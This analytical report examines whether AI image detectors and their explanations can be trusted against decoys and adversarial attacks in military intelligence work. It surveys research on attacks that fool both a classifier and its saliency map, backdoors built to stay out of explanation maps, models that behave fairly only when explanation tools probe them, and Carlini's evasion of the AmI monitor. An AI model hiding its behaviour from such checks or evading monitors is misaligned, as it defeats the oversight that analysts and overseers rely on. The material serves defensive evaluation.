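He and colleagues tried adding two measures of quality to the reasons. For visual fidelity, software breaks the reason into separate claims about the picture, such as "is there a clock on the building?", and a second model checks each of them. The score is the share it confirms. Contrastiveness measures how far the reason supports the given answer more than the alternatives. If *p₀* is the probability that the reason implies the given answer and *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities for the alternatives, the score is

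*p₀* / (*p₀* + *p₁* + *p₂* + …).

When participants saw the product of the two scores beside the written reason, their accuracy at judging the model's answers rose by 11.1 percentage points, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. This is the clearest recent evidence that changing an explanation can reduce misplaced belief.

Neither score would automatically expose a decoy. Suppose the reason given for labeling a decoy as a launcher is "eight-wheeled vehicle with a cylindrical canister". A second model would confirm the wheels and the canister, giving perfect visual fidelity. If the reason implies "launcher" with a probability of 0.95 and "fuel truck" with a probability of 0.10, contrastiveness is 0.95 / 1.05, or about 0.90, which is a high score. If somebody adds "inflatable launcher" to the list of possible labels, also at 0.95, the score drops to 0.95 / 2.00, or about 0.48.

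The measure works like a small, automatic version of the method of competing hypotheses, and it too depends on somebody having thought of the right alternative. In a set of multiple-choice questions, right answers had clearly higher contrastiveness than wrong ones, by 0.26 on average. In a set of blind people's questions about their own photographs, software had to invent the alternatives, and the average difference was zero. The invented alternatives may be only part of the reason, because the two sets differed in other ways too.

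### Explanations and trust in wrong answers

Like the dog experiment, an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani suggests that explanations can make people accept mistakes. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the 41 participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust a faulty model when it came with a misleading explanation as when it came with none, although the model made the same wrong decisions in both cases. Somebody had designed those explanations to mislead, which an enemy with a good decoy would not need to do.

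Text can have a similar effect. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants judged whether statements were true with the help of AI feedback that was sometimes deliberately false. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones. The participants judged short statements rather than images, but a written reason attached to a detection is also a short statement.

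Trained people can also trust an AI too much when it explains its output. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. Their average trust rating was 7.3 for an AI without explanations, 8.4 for their own manual scoring and 8.8 for an AI with explanations. One participant wrote that "explanations were the confirmation for me". The study concluded that these results were strong evidence of misplaced trust. But a high rating alone does not show that people trust a system too much, because they can reasonably trust it more if its explanations help them catch its errors.

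Asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to choose one. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested whether text written by a language model improved saliency maps, mainly by measuring how well people felt they understood the system and how much they trusted it. An analyst might rate both highly even when looking at a decoy.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) studied security analysts, who also face opponents trying to fool them. In simulated tasks with a small group, the style of explanation affected the analysts' accuracy, their workload and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. The paper recommends giving experienced analysts counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the system to give another answer. For a launcher, this might be "with a shorter tube, the score would fall below the threshold".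 An analyst could then measure the tube, but someone building a decoy would have made it long enough to pass.

### Trained image analysts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help anyone, including trained image analysts, recognise military decoys. The nearest military study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were less prone than 702 comparable members of the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little.

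The experiment varied who gave the advice, not whether it came with reasons. The participants were cadets, not yet officers, let alone image analysts. Fewer than half of those invited took part, so the volunteers may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. The researchers think West Point's teaching about AI helped, but say they cannot prove it.

A detector's good record may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If analysts behave the same way, nine months of accurate reports would make them more likely to accept decoys as real in the tenth. Explanations that had looked right throughout those months would probably add to this effect.

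## Can the explanation be deceived along with the detection?

Nguyen and colleagues altered photographs to make a network mislabel them, but they did not try to control the saliency maps that people saw. An opponent might try to do both. A saliency map depends on the same image and model as the score, so someone who can change the image or the model may be able to change both the map and the score.

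### Where a saliency map comes from

One kind of saliency map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is mathematically the score's slope. Other kinds are made by covering parts of the image or using the network's intermediate results.

Suppose a toy detector measures the strength of a tube's outline and the strength of the concrete's in a picture, and uses the larger value as its score. If the tube's value is 0.91 and the concrete's is 0.90, the score is 0.91. The map explaining the score marks only the tube, because a slight change in the concrete's value wouldn't change the score. If somebody raises the concrete's value to 0.92, the score rises by only 0.01, but the map then marks only the concrete.

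Many neural networks contain thousands of switches like this one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, explains that the score of such a network changes gradually while its slope map jumps at each switch. It cites papers in which researchers found tiny image changes that barely affect the answer but change the map drastically, though it does not prove this result itself.

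The score can also change while the explanation stays the same, because between switches the total behind the score follows a straight-line formula. Suppose the total is 10 times the tube plus 2 times the concrete, minus 6. With both at 0.5, the total is 0 and the score is 0.50. Raising the tube to 0.9 lifts the total to 4 and the score to 0.98. The slopes of the total are 10 and 2 in both cases, so a map of them does not change.

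An attacker who can set every pixel has far more freedom than this. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common size in these experiments, contains 150,528 numbers, and the attacker needs to control only a label and a rather blurry explanation map.

### Discrediting a correct report

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, distinguishes attacks that change the explanation but not the answer from attacks that change the answer but not the explanation. Changing only the explanation could help an opponent whose launcher the detector has found. If the explanation map highlights trees instead of the launcher, an analyst who has learned to distrust such maps may discard a correct report.

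Most early attacks of this kind needed the model's weights. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the system's answers and explanations. The researchers blended faint traces of a second picture into each photograph and tested this on two networks with three kinds of explanation map. The maps changed much more than they did under random noise of the same strength, while the networks' confidence stayed about the same. The researchers tested only digital images, and they describe their strongest alterations as quite visible.

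They measured how much the map changed, not which part of the image it ended up highlighting. They therefore showed that the attack could make a map confusing, but not that it could make one reassuring. A changed map may also be accurate because, as Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) point out in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, the altered image may contain stronger evidence for the same label in a new place.

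### Changing the answer without changing the map

To avoid this ambiguity, Subramanya and his co-authors allowed themselves to change only one square of each photograph, covering about 8% of it. Any wrong answer had to come from that square, so an accurate map should highlight it. They compared an ordinary adversarial pattern with one that they had also designed to stay out of the map, using 50,000 photographs:

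| Pattern | Aim | Achieved the aim | Share of the map's weight inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One chosen wrong label | 99.98% | 76% |
| Designed to avoid the map | One chosen wrong label | 78% | 7% |
| Ordinary | Any wrong label | 99.9% | 51% |
| Designed to avoid the map | Any wrong label | 99.9% | 3% |

A map that highlighted everything equally would put 8% of its weight in the square, so the redesigned patterns were highlighted less than plain background. Keeping the patterns out of the map reduced the attacker's successes by about a fifth when he wanted one particular label, such as "launcher" for a fuel truck. It did not reduce them when any wrong label would do. An opponent who only wants to hide a launcher gains little from disguising the map, because the detector usually produces no map for a launcher it doesn't report.

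Subramanya and colleagues had full access to the network and pasted their patterns into digital images. The patterns also caused errors in a second kind of map, which the software made by covering parts of the image.

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks that slightly change the whole image, using 1,000 photographs, two networks and four kinds of explanation map. A different Zhang team filmed the Jeep for RAND. In 96% to 100% of cases, the networks gave the wrong label that the attackers had picked at random, and the maps still closely resembled those of the original photographs. The attackers could also make the map highlight a randomly chosen circle or rectangle. They had complete access to the network and the explanation software, and again worked on screen.

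One proposed reason that an attacker can deceive both the detector and its explanation is that each kind of explanation map captures only one aspect of what the network does, which leaves a gap between prediction and explanation. Even a map whose values must add up to the difference in score between the image and a reference picture leaves room for an attacker. If the reference is the original photograph and the alteration raised the score by 0.9, the values must add up to 0.9. But over 50,176 pixels, that averages less than 0.00002 per pixel, and the analyst does not have the original photograph to use as a reference.

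An analyst could ask for several kinds of map, because an image designed to fool one often fails to fool another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest this defence, but they also tried each attack on the three kinds of map it was not designed for, and in six of the 12 combinations the map still came out closer to the innocent one than it did after an ordinary attack that ignored maps. Two maps that agree are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and an attacker who knew about both could try to fool them together.

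Attackers may not need full access to the system. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports fooling networks and their explanation maps together without access to the networks' internal calculations. The attackers still had to run images through the system and see its scores.

### Whom the explanation has to convince

None of these attacks matters unless a person accepts the result. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, compare the model's answer and explanation with the truth and with what the person would have said herself. Their main cases look like this with launchers:

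| Answer | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The detector reports a real launcher, and the map marks trees |
| Wrong | Fits the wrong answer | It reports a fuel truck as a launcher, and the map marks the truck's long tank |
| Wrong | Fits neither the answer nor the truth | It reports a fuel truck as a launcher, and the map marks an empty road |
| Wrong | Fits both the answer and the truth | It reports a launcher as a crane, and the map marks a long shape that could be either |

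Almost any explanation could deceive a person with no expertise. To deceive someone with moderate knowledge, the explanation would have to fit the picture or the answer. Vadillo and colleagues think an expert could be deceived only through ambiguity, for instance when a picture contains two objects and the explanation map marks the less important one.

They also describe an attack that confirms a person's mistake. Suppose an analyst mistakes a launcher under canvas for a bus, while the detector correctly reports a launcher. The attacker only has to make the detector report a bus too. This is Magruder's Principle applied to software. An explanation that pointed to the bus-like outline would help the attacker.

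The framework is an argument without experimental evidence. Its experts are hard to deceive largely because it defines them as able to see the truth in the picture, and a good decoy is built to stop them from seeing it.

*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), a short paper funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, examines this problem for image analysts. It shows two altered images, one whose explanation map reveals the attack and one whose manipulated map hides it. People generally can't see such alterations, so they rely on the maps. The team built a prototype in which users sort tampered images from clean ones with the help of maps, but they report no results from it.

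### Models altered to mislead

An attacker who tampers with the model can control its explanations before anyone takes a picture. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists manipulated images, altered models, corrupted training data and backdoors as the most common threats to explanations.

Saliency maps can expose an ordinary backdoor because they tend to highlight the mark that triggers it. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes models trained to avoid this. In one version, the mark changes the model's answer and makes the map highlight something harmless. In another, the mark changes the answer but not the map. An agency that checked a purchased model for backdoors by inspecting its maps could miss both.

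According to *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024), which proposes a defence, such attacks slightly adjust an existing model using marked images with the labels and explanations the attacker wants. A supplier could do this, or anyone who can replace the model file before the agency installs it. The published tests used digital images.

A model can also behave differently when an explanation program examines it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes models that discriminate in real cases but look fair when two popular programs, LIME and SHAP, explain them. These programs run the model on many altered copies of a case, and the copies differ enough from real cases that a model can treat them differently. Maps made by covering parts of an image also rely on altered copies, so they may share this weakness.

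### Written reasons that did not drive the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the real cause of the answer. An explanation written by a separate model may never have been connected to the detector's score, in which case an opponent does not need to corrupt it.

Vadillo and colleagues describe a kind of misleading explanation that Lakkaraju and Bastani tested on people. A simple set of rules closely matched a model's decisions but used acceptable factors in place of the ones the model relied on. The person who wrote the rules did not need to control the model or its inputs.

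The same thing could happen with launchers by accident. Suppose a detector responds only to concrete pads, and in 95% of the pictures a pad and a tube appear together or not at all. The rule "report a launcher if there is a tube" will agree with the detector 95% of the time. Someone who checks the rule against the detector's past reports will probably accept it, and will not expect the detector to report a fuel truck parked on a pad.

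Masking the tube and running the detector again would help to expose such a rule, but the test is imperfect because a picture with a grey box in it is itself unlike the pictures the detector was trained on. No published test appears to show a target on the ground steering a model's written reasons, so there is better evidence that the explanations are faulty than that an opponent could exploit the fault.

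### Explanations as alarms

Some researchers use explanations to catch manipulated images. The best evidence close to military use comes from radar. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) tested three radar image classifiers on images with added bright reflections that caused errors. Saliency maps that marked 50 pixels covered 55% to 91% of the false reflections, depending on the attack and the classifier, and maps that marked 10 pixels covered 24% to 74%. These figures do not show how much of the genuine vehicle the maps also marked. The attacks aimed to fool the classifier, so the results may not hold against an attacker who also tries to control the map.

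Another approach is to make the explanations harder to manipulate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one explanation program on images from their own attack, after which the attack could no longer produce innocent-looking maps for it. But a map that resists manipulation may still be wrong. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a model's map could be very stable and still point to a misleading region.

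*NeuroTrace* (2026) traces how information flows through the whole network instead of using saliency maps. Its detectors worked across several types of attack, on images and malicious software. Like earlier monitors, it may fail against an attacker who designs his images with the monitor in mind.

### The case of AmI

AmI, a monitor for face recognition, shows how hard it is to judge such a monitor from its published results. Tao, Ma and colleagues introduced it in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). They reasoned that a network should recognise the face in a real photograph by its eyes, nose and mouth, and the face in a tampered one by something people can't see. They swapped noses and other features between photographs to find the parts of the network that responded to them. They then made a copy of the network with those parts strengthened and the rest weakened. If the copy and the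 original named different people, AmI flagged the photograph.

Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of altered photographs across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary ones. A leading rival caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23%. A major conference gave the paper a distinction reserved for the top 3% of submissions.

A few months later, Carlini (2019) reported in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that it is not. He altered photographs to fool the original network, without trying to evade AmI, and then checked whether each one got past AmI anyway. If not, he tried again. He always succeeded eventually, with a median of 25 attempts, and so put AmI's detection rate at 0%.

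That figure applies to an attacker who can check whether each attempt worked. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 3%, so AmI was rejecting roughly 97% of single attempts. Carlini expected an attack designed with AmI in mind to need far fewer.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reran both studies, and Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, extended the work. They found that AmI's results depended on one number, which controls how much it strengthens the chosen parts of the network. The original paper did not define this number. At its default value of 60, AmI did much worse than Tao and colleagues had reported, and each attack needed its own value to match the claim:

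| Attack | Caught, as reported in 2018 | Caught at the default setting | Setting that matches the 2018 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first version | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second version | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first version | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second version | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| One change to the whole image | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Repeated small changes | 90% | 61% | 14 |

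An agency would have to know which attack was coming before it could choose the setting. Results also differed between computers. In one small comparison, AmI caught none of four altered photographs on a Linux machine and two of the same four on a Mac, though the machines also ran different deep-learning software.

Ma and Ye also argue that Carlini tested AmI only at the default setting, and that a setting of 5 would have caught his altered photographs. Their evidence is thin. They retested three photographs that had got past AmI, and it caught all three. When they ran 6,705 altered photographs at the new setting, AmI flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network had still identified correctly.

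Ma and Ye classify those 4,948 as false alarms, which is a little harsh, since these photographs had been altered too. They also do not report how often AmI flagged unaltered photographs at this setting. Still, an analyst learns almost nothing from an alarm that sounds for 92% of the harmless cases and 100% of the harmful ones. Ma and Ye's re-examination does more to support Carlini's doubts about AmI than to resolve them.

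### What a country without the detector could do

A missile commander usually has neither the model nor its explanations. He could build a substitute model, which worked well in RAND's test for an attacker who could change every pixel. To deceive the explanation too, his pattern would have to fool both the real detector and whatever kind of explanation map its analysts use, and still work when painted on metal and seen from above. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) notes that changes of viewpoint and camera noise often defeat alterations that work on screen. Alterations must be large to survive these changes, which makes them easier for a person to notice. No physical test of an attack on an explanation appears to have been published.

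An enemy commander also can't see which attempts succeed. Carlini could throw away his failures, but a commander who painted 50 launchers with patterns that each had a 3% chance of fooling the monitor would get one or two past it on average, without knowing which ones.

Decoys do not have this problem, since a good copy can lead the detector to give a convincing explanation even if the copy's builder knows nothing about the detector. A commander can also create the ambiguity that Vadillo and colleagues think might deceive an expert, for instance by parking a launcher among cranes and pipes.

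Leaked explanations help the enemy. Vadillo and colleagues warn that explanations reveal which features matter to the detector, and Pesce and colleagues needed only answers and explanations for their attack. Sharing explanations helps an agency's partners check reports, but it also gives more information to anyone who breaks into a partner's network.

An army that runs its detector on drones should also expect the enemy to recover a copy from a crash. Printed patterns work best against cameras on low-flying drones, so an attack on both the detection and the explanation map is most plausible there. Against satellites, a country would probably do better to corrupt the model before the agency installs it. It could then choose a trigger large and plain enough to survive the blur in satellite images, instead of relying on whatever weaknesses the model already has.

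## Should analysts rely on a detector they cannot question when the target may be deceiving it?

An analyst can usually rely on an opaque detector to decide where to look, but she should rarely rely on it alone for a decision she cannot undo. Between those two cases, it depends on what she would do with the report and what else she can check. The detector's score and explanation won't help her much, because they can look the same for a real launcher and a good decoy.

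### What an analyst can truthfully write

The analyst also has to describe the report to people who may act on it, under rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as later amended, analysts should describe the factors that affect their sources' credibility, which can include accuracy, age, bias and "possible denial and deception". ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* uses the same phrase in defining a source descriptor, the short note on how good a source is. Both documents allow a warning about deception, but neither requires one for every source.

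The sourcing rules count a data record as a source, so they can cover a detector's report. But an analyst has to take her description of an intelligence source from the original document, and has to disclose and explain any substantial change she makes to it. This makes sense for a spy's report, because the officer who runs the spy usually knows him better than the analyst does, but a detector's report may contain only a label, a place and a score. The analyst can add that this opponent uses decoys, but she may not know whether anybody ever tested the detector against them. The detector's owner does know, and should include that in the report, along with the precision and the threshold.

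ODNI's newer directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives analysts some help. Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, and staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must also list their models in a registry and, where relevant, design AI so that analysts can meet the analytic standards. But analysts still need some basis for deciding whether to reject a report.

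Parts of these rules are already out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum on which ODNI had based its rules for managing AI risk. It gave officials 90 days to write new policy, including a classified annex. It also calls for "robust" AI, meaning AI that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, even outside its intended conditions. A detector could meet this definition and still report a good decoy as a launcher, because a decoy in an open field on a clear day is well within those intended conditions.

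The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite findings made with AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* lists how much confidence to place in such findings among the practical questions agencies now face.

ODNI does fix the meaning of words about likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. An analyst who mistook a score of 0.91 for a probability would write "very likely". In the launcher example, the detector's precision was 70% without decoys, which is "likely", and 31% with 100 decoys, which is "unlikely". If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the decoys are out, her estimate is 56%, which is barely "likely". She could truthfully write:

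> A launcher is likely at this site. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one machine detection that no person has confirmed. The detector was right about 70% of the time in tests without decoys. We do not know which features of the image led to the detection. We assume a one-in-five chance that the opponent is using decoys this month. If so, a launcher here is unlikely. Fresh tracks or a warm engine would raise our estimate.

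This warning follows ODNI's rules by keeping likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, stating the most important assumption, and identifying what would change the judgment. It would lose its value if analysts pasted it into every report.

Some readers may never see such a note. The sourcing rules cover written analytic products, so they probably don't apply to a marker on a targeting screen. In a crisis, an agency can also send out a product without full sourcing and add the sourcing up to 30 days later, by which time the launcher may have moved.

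### Do analysts need the detector's reasons?

The argument for demanding reasons is that a detector produces the same kind of label and score whether or not it has been deceived. An analyst can tell the difference only by examining the evidence behind each report. An opaque detector does not show that evidence, so she should not rely on it against an opponent who may be deceiving it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has defended a similar position. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are often unreliable, and that people should use models they can read. She was mainly concerned with areas such as criminal justice and health care, where models do not face enemy decoys.

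An analyst can look for tracks or ask for a heat image without knowing anything about the model, so the argument is wrong to assume that the evidence behind the report is the only evidence available. A detector can also give readable reasons for a wrong answer, as the template matcher did when it ranked an inflatable launcher above a real one. Bruce opens his article with a caution from Cynthia Grabo, an American specialist in warning of attacks, that the most expert analysts can be as vulnerable to deception as novices.

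Knowing the reasons for a detector's report still helps an analyst decide what to check next. If the detector responds mainly to a launcher's outline, a second photograph of the outline adds little, but a heat measurement may add a lot. Engineers can learn what the detector responds to by testing it on many altered images, so the analyst doesn't need a separate reason with each report.

### Is tested performance enough?

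People rely on aspirin because somebody has tested it, and an agency can test a detector against deception by paying a team to build decoys and camouflage. On this view, if the detector does well enough against the team, analysts can rely on it without knowing the reasons for its results.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London noted that doctors often use treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued that verifying a medical system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works. The White House memorandum also emphasizes testing and never mentions explanations, though it does not claim that testing is sufficient.

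The comparison with medicine is weak because an opponent, unlike a disease, can look for a way around the detector after the trial. If he is saving his best trick, as in Axelrod's model, the team's trial may not include it.

Supporters of testing can reply that explanations have the same problem. A saliency map that helped in peacetime also becomes misleading when good decoys appear. A trial at least gives the analyst a measured error rate for some kinds of deception, while no published experiment shows that explanations help anyone recognise a decoy. I think the supporters are right that testing is better than explanations, but that doesn't show that testing is enough.

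### Should reliance depend on the stakes?

A more flexible position is that, for each decision, an analyst should ask what the opponent knows about the detector, what he would gain by fooling it, and how much harm a mistake would do. The first two answers affect how likely the detector's report is to be true, and the third affects how likely it has to be before anyone acts on it.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued for the last of these points in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), holding that how sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach to the opponent's knowledge. They concluded that attacks computed to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies, largely because the attacker needs so much information and has few practical ways to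 deliver the attack. This conclusion doesn't apply to decoys, which need much less information.

If acting on a true report would gain *B* and acting on a false one would cost *C*, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the report is true exceeds

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

| Decision | Cost of a mistake compared with the gain | Chance needed | Act if no decoys (70%)? | Act if 100 decoys (31%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
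| Send a drone for another look | 1/19 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Move an air defence battery | Equal | 50% | Yes | No |
| Bomb a site in a town | 9 times | 90% | No | No |

The costs are invented, but the pattern is general. A commander should send the drone and should not bomb the town, whether or not the opponent is using decoys. The possibility of deception changes only the decision about the battery, where the commander should act unless the chance that the 100 decoys have been deployed is above about 33%.

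One objection is that nobody can measure the chance that the target is deceiving the detector, so analysts will choose a number that supports what they already believe, as some did with Iraq. Writing the number down before any reports arrive would make that harder to do.

Another objection is that this position encourages doubt just before an attack, when an opponent has the most reason to deceive but a true warning is also worth the most. The formula accounts for this because *B* also gets larger then. If putting troops on alert has few downsides and failing to do so could be a disaster, the commander should do it even if the report is probably false.

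This position seems better than the other two because it doesn't treat all uses of a detector alike. It still needs numbers from trials, since without them the 31% is a guess. If every important decision needs more certainty than the detector can provide, the agency has to get its evidence elsewhere.

### Trials by a team of deceivers

American agencies have the authority to run such trials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lets staff use malicious techniques against an agency's own AI, for instance to test it, if the agency's chief AI officer approves in advance. The White House ordered plans for a national security AI test range and gave officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods for review. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks battlefield AI and assesses the results.

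There do not seem to be public figures on how often a detector reports a decoy, either from these efforts or from the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon measure how well attacks work on the models it uses, because results vary between models.

Suppose a team sets out 100 decoys and the detector reports 80 of them as real targets. The true reporting rate for decoys of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%, which would put precision in the month with 100 decoys between 30% and 33%. So a trial of this size would be large enough to estimate precision. The bigger uncertainty is whether the enemy's decoys are like the team's.

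The enemy's decoys may well be better than those the agency's team builds to test the detector. The enemy owns real launchers and can copy them exactly, while the team may be working from photographs. The enemy can also photograph an outdoor trial by satellite and learn which tricks the agency already knows about. The team has an advantage too, because it can see the detector's reports and improve any decoy that fails, which the enemy usually cannot do.

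A trial should also include the analysts. If a detector mistakes 80 decoys for targets, an agency whose analysts reject 60 of them has a different problem from one whose analysts accept them all. Neither figure is publicly available for any detector, so measuring both would be useful even if the team's decoys were imperfect.

### Secrecy and rotation

An agency might instead try to keep the enemy from learning what would fool the detector. In the small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, secrecy did little to protect a program that was right 73% of the time on ordinary pictures:

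| What the attacker had | Program's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and his own training pictures were blurred | 20% |

Keeping everything secret saved at most 12 of the 65 percentage points the attack could take away. Secrecy may help more against paint on a truck, which gives the attacker less control over the image.

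Zhang and colleagues also considered keeping spare models. The owner would split the training data into several parts, train a separate model on each, use one, and replace it if a spy stole it. They thought this would generally do more harm than good unless the owner had unlimited data, because each model would learn from fewer examples and be weaker. For a rare launcher with a few hundred pictures, the loss in performance could be severe.

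Neither measure stops a good decoy, because its builder only has to copy the launcher. Rotating sensors is more promising. Suppose the agency checks each report with one of three other sensors, chosen at random. Each sensor finds 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm at 2% of other sites. The opponent can afford decoys that fool only one of these sensors, and they fool it 80% of the time. If he knows which sensor the agency will use, precision after the check is 39%, as in the earlier example with the heated decoys. If he has to guess, precision is about 64%.

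The enemy can respond by building decoys that fool all three sensors, but each decoy then costs more. He could also learn the schedule from a spy, or from seeing which decoys the agency bombs. Cloud might rule out one of the sensors, which he could predict from the weather forecast. Rotation therefore works best when the agency has several sensors that are about equally good and does not follow a pattern.

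### Comparison over time

The Air Force team that exposed the bunkers at Chekhov and Sharapovo used ten years of pictures. The same approach can work on launchers if real ones behave differently from decoys over several weeks. Suppose a real launcher has a 30% chance of moving each week, while a decoy stays where it is. After four weeks, only 24% of real launchers would still be in place, so a decoy would be about four times as likely as a real launcher to still be there.

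This helps an agency that is counting an arsenal, but not a commander who has to decide tonight. The opponent can also counter it by moving his decoys, or by putting them out years before he needs them so that they look like part of the landscape. He then has to pay to move and guard them for all that time, and the longer a decoy stays in one place, the more time the other side has to identify it.

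### A second kind of source

A second source helps most when it measures something the decoy doesn't imitate. Zhang and colleagues imagined a system that combines cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and concluded that combining sources lowers the risk from computed attacks. How much the combination helps depends on how many sources have to agree.

Suppose each of three sensors finds 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm at 2% of other sites, and their errors are independent. Camouflage against one sensor lowers that sensor's chance of finding a launcher to 30%. A decoy made for one sensor fools it 80% of the time and each of the other two 2% of the time.

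| Sensors that must agree | Ordinary launcher reported | Launcher camouflaged against one sensor | Decoy made for one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 99% | 81% |
| Any two | 97% | 86% | 3% |
| All three | 73% | 24% | 0.03% |

An opponent needs to fool only one sensor to pass off a decoy if a single detection is enough for a report, or to hide a launcher if all three sensors must agree. Requiring two is a good compromise here because he must then fool at least two sensors to do either. If he builds decoys that fool each of two sensors 80% of the time, the system will report 65% of them, but each decoy will cost him more.

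The second source could also be a person. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues that spies will become more important for confirming what technical sensors report, because AI will make false information so common. A spy who has stood beside the launcher can know things that no camera can measure. But Mulligan also warns that informants can use AI to invent plausible reports with false documents and photographs.

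An opponent may also feed the same lie to two sources. According to Bruce, White House staff in the early 1980s noticed that secret reports from Soviet sources repeated themes from Soviet propaganda, and some wondered whether the intelligence agencies were unknowingly passing on disinformation. That is a reason to ask how each source got its information before counting the two as independent, but the CIA's experience with Nosenko shows the danger of treating every agreement as a trick.

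An agency doesn't have to check every report. Suppose it picks ten of the month's reports at random and finds out what is really there. In a month without decoys, about seven will be launchers, and in a month with 100 decoys, about three will be. If the agency treats four or fewer launchers as a warning, it will notice the 100 decoys about 83% of the time and raise a false warning in about 5% of months without decoys. An opponent could use fewer decoys to avoid notice. With 25 decoys, 54% of the reports would be launchers and the agency would notice the decoys only about a quarter of the time, but he would also deceive it less.

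### One reported launcher, three explanations

An analyst can apply these checks to a single report using Richards Heuer's method of competing hypotheses. She lists the possible explanations and the evidence, and asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. She then sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, tries to disprove each explanation, and checks which evidence her conclusion depends on. Finally, she reports how likely each explanation is and what future observations would change her mind.

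Heuer treated deception as a special case, arguing that an analyst should not dismiss it just because she sees no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. He said she should first search for evidence of it.

Suppose the detector reports "launcher, 0.91". The object could be a real launcher, a decoy, or an ordinary false alarm such as a fuel truck. The analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the opponent has put out 100 decoys. On average, she can expect 45 reports of real launchers, 16 of decoys and 19 ordinary false alarms, so her starting estimates are 56%, 20% and 24%. The middle columns below show how often she would expect each piece of evidence under each explanation. I made up these figures, except those for the saliency map, which come from the earlier example.

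| Evidence | If real | If decoy | If false alarm | Estimate afterwards (real / decoy / false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score close to 0.91 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 68% / 24% / 7% |
| Saliency map marks the launch tube | 95% | 95% | 30% | 72% / 26% / 2% |
| Engine is cold | 50% | 95% | 60% | 58% / 39% / 2% |
| No tracks on soft ground | 5% | 60% | 40% | 11% / 86% / 3% |
| No support vehicles nearby | 20% | 70% | 90% | 3% / 92% / 5% |

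The score and the saliency map make an ordinary false alarm much less likely, but they don't help the analyst tell a launcher from a decoy. The odds between those two are 45 to 16 both before and after the analyst sees the score and the map. The cold engine helps only a little, because a launcher parked for a day would also be cold. The missing tracks help much more, because a heavy vehicle can hardly cross soft ground without leaving any.

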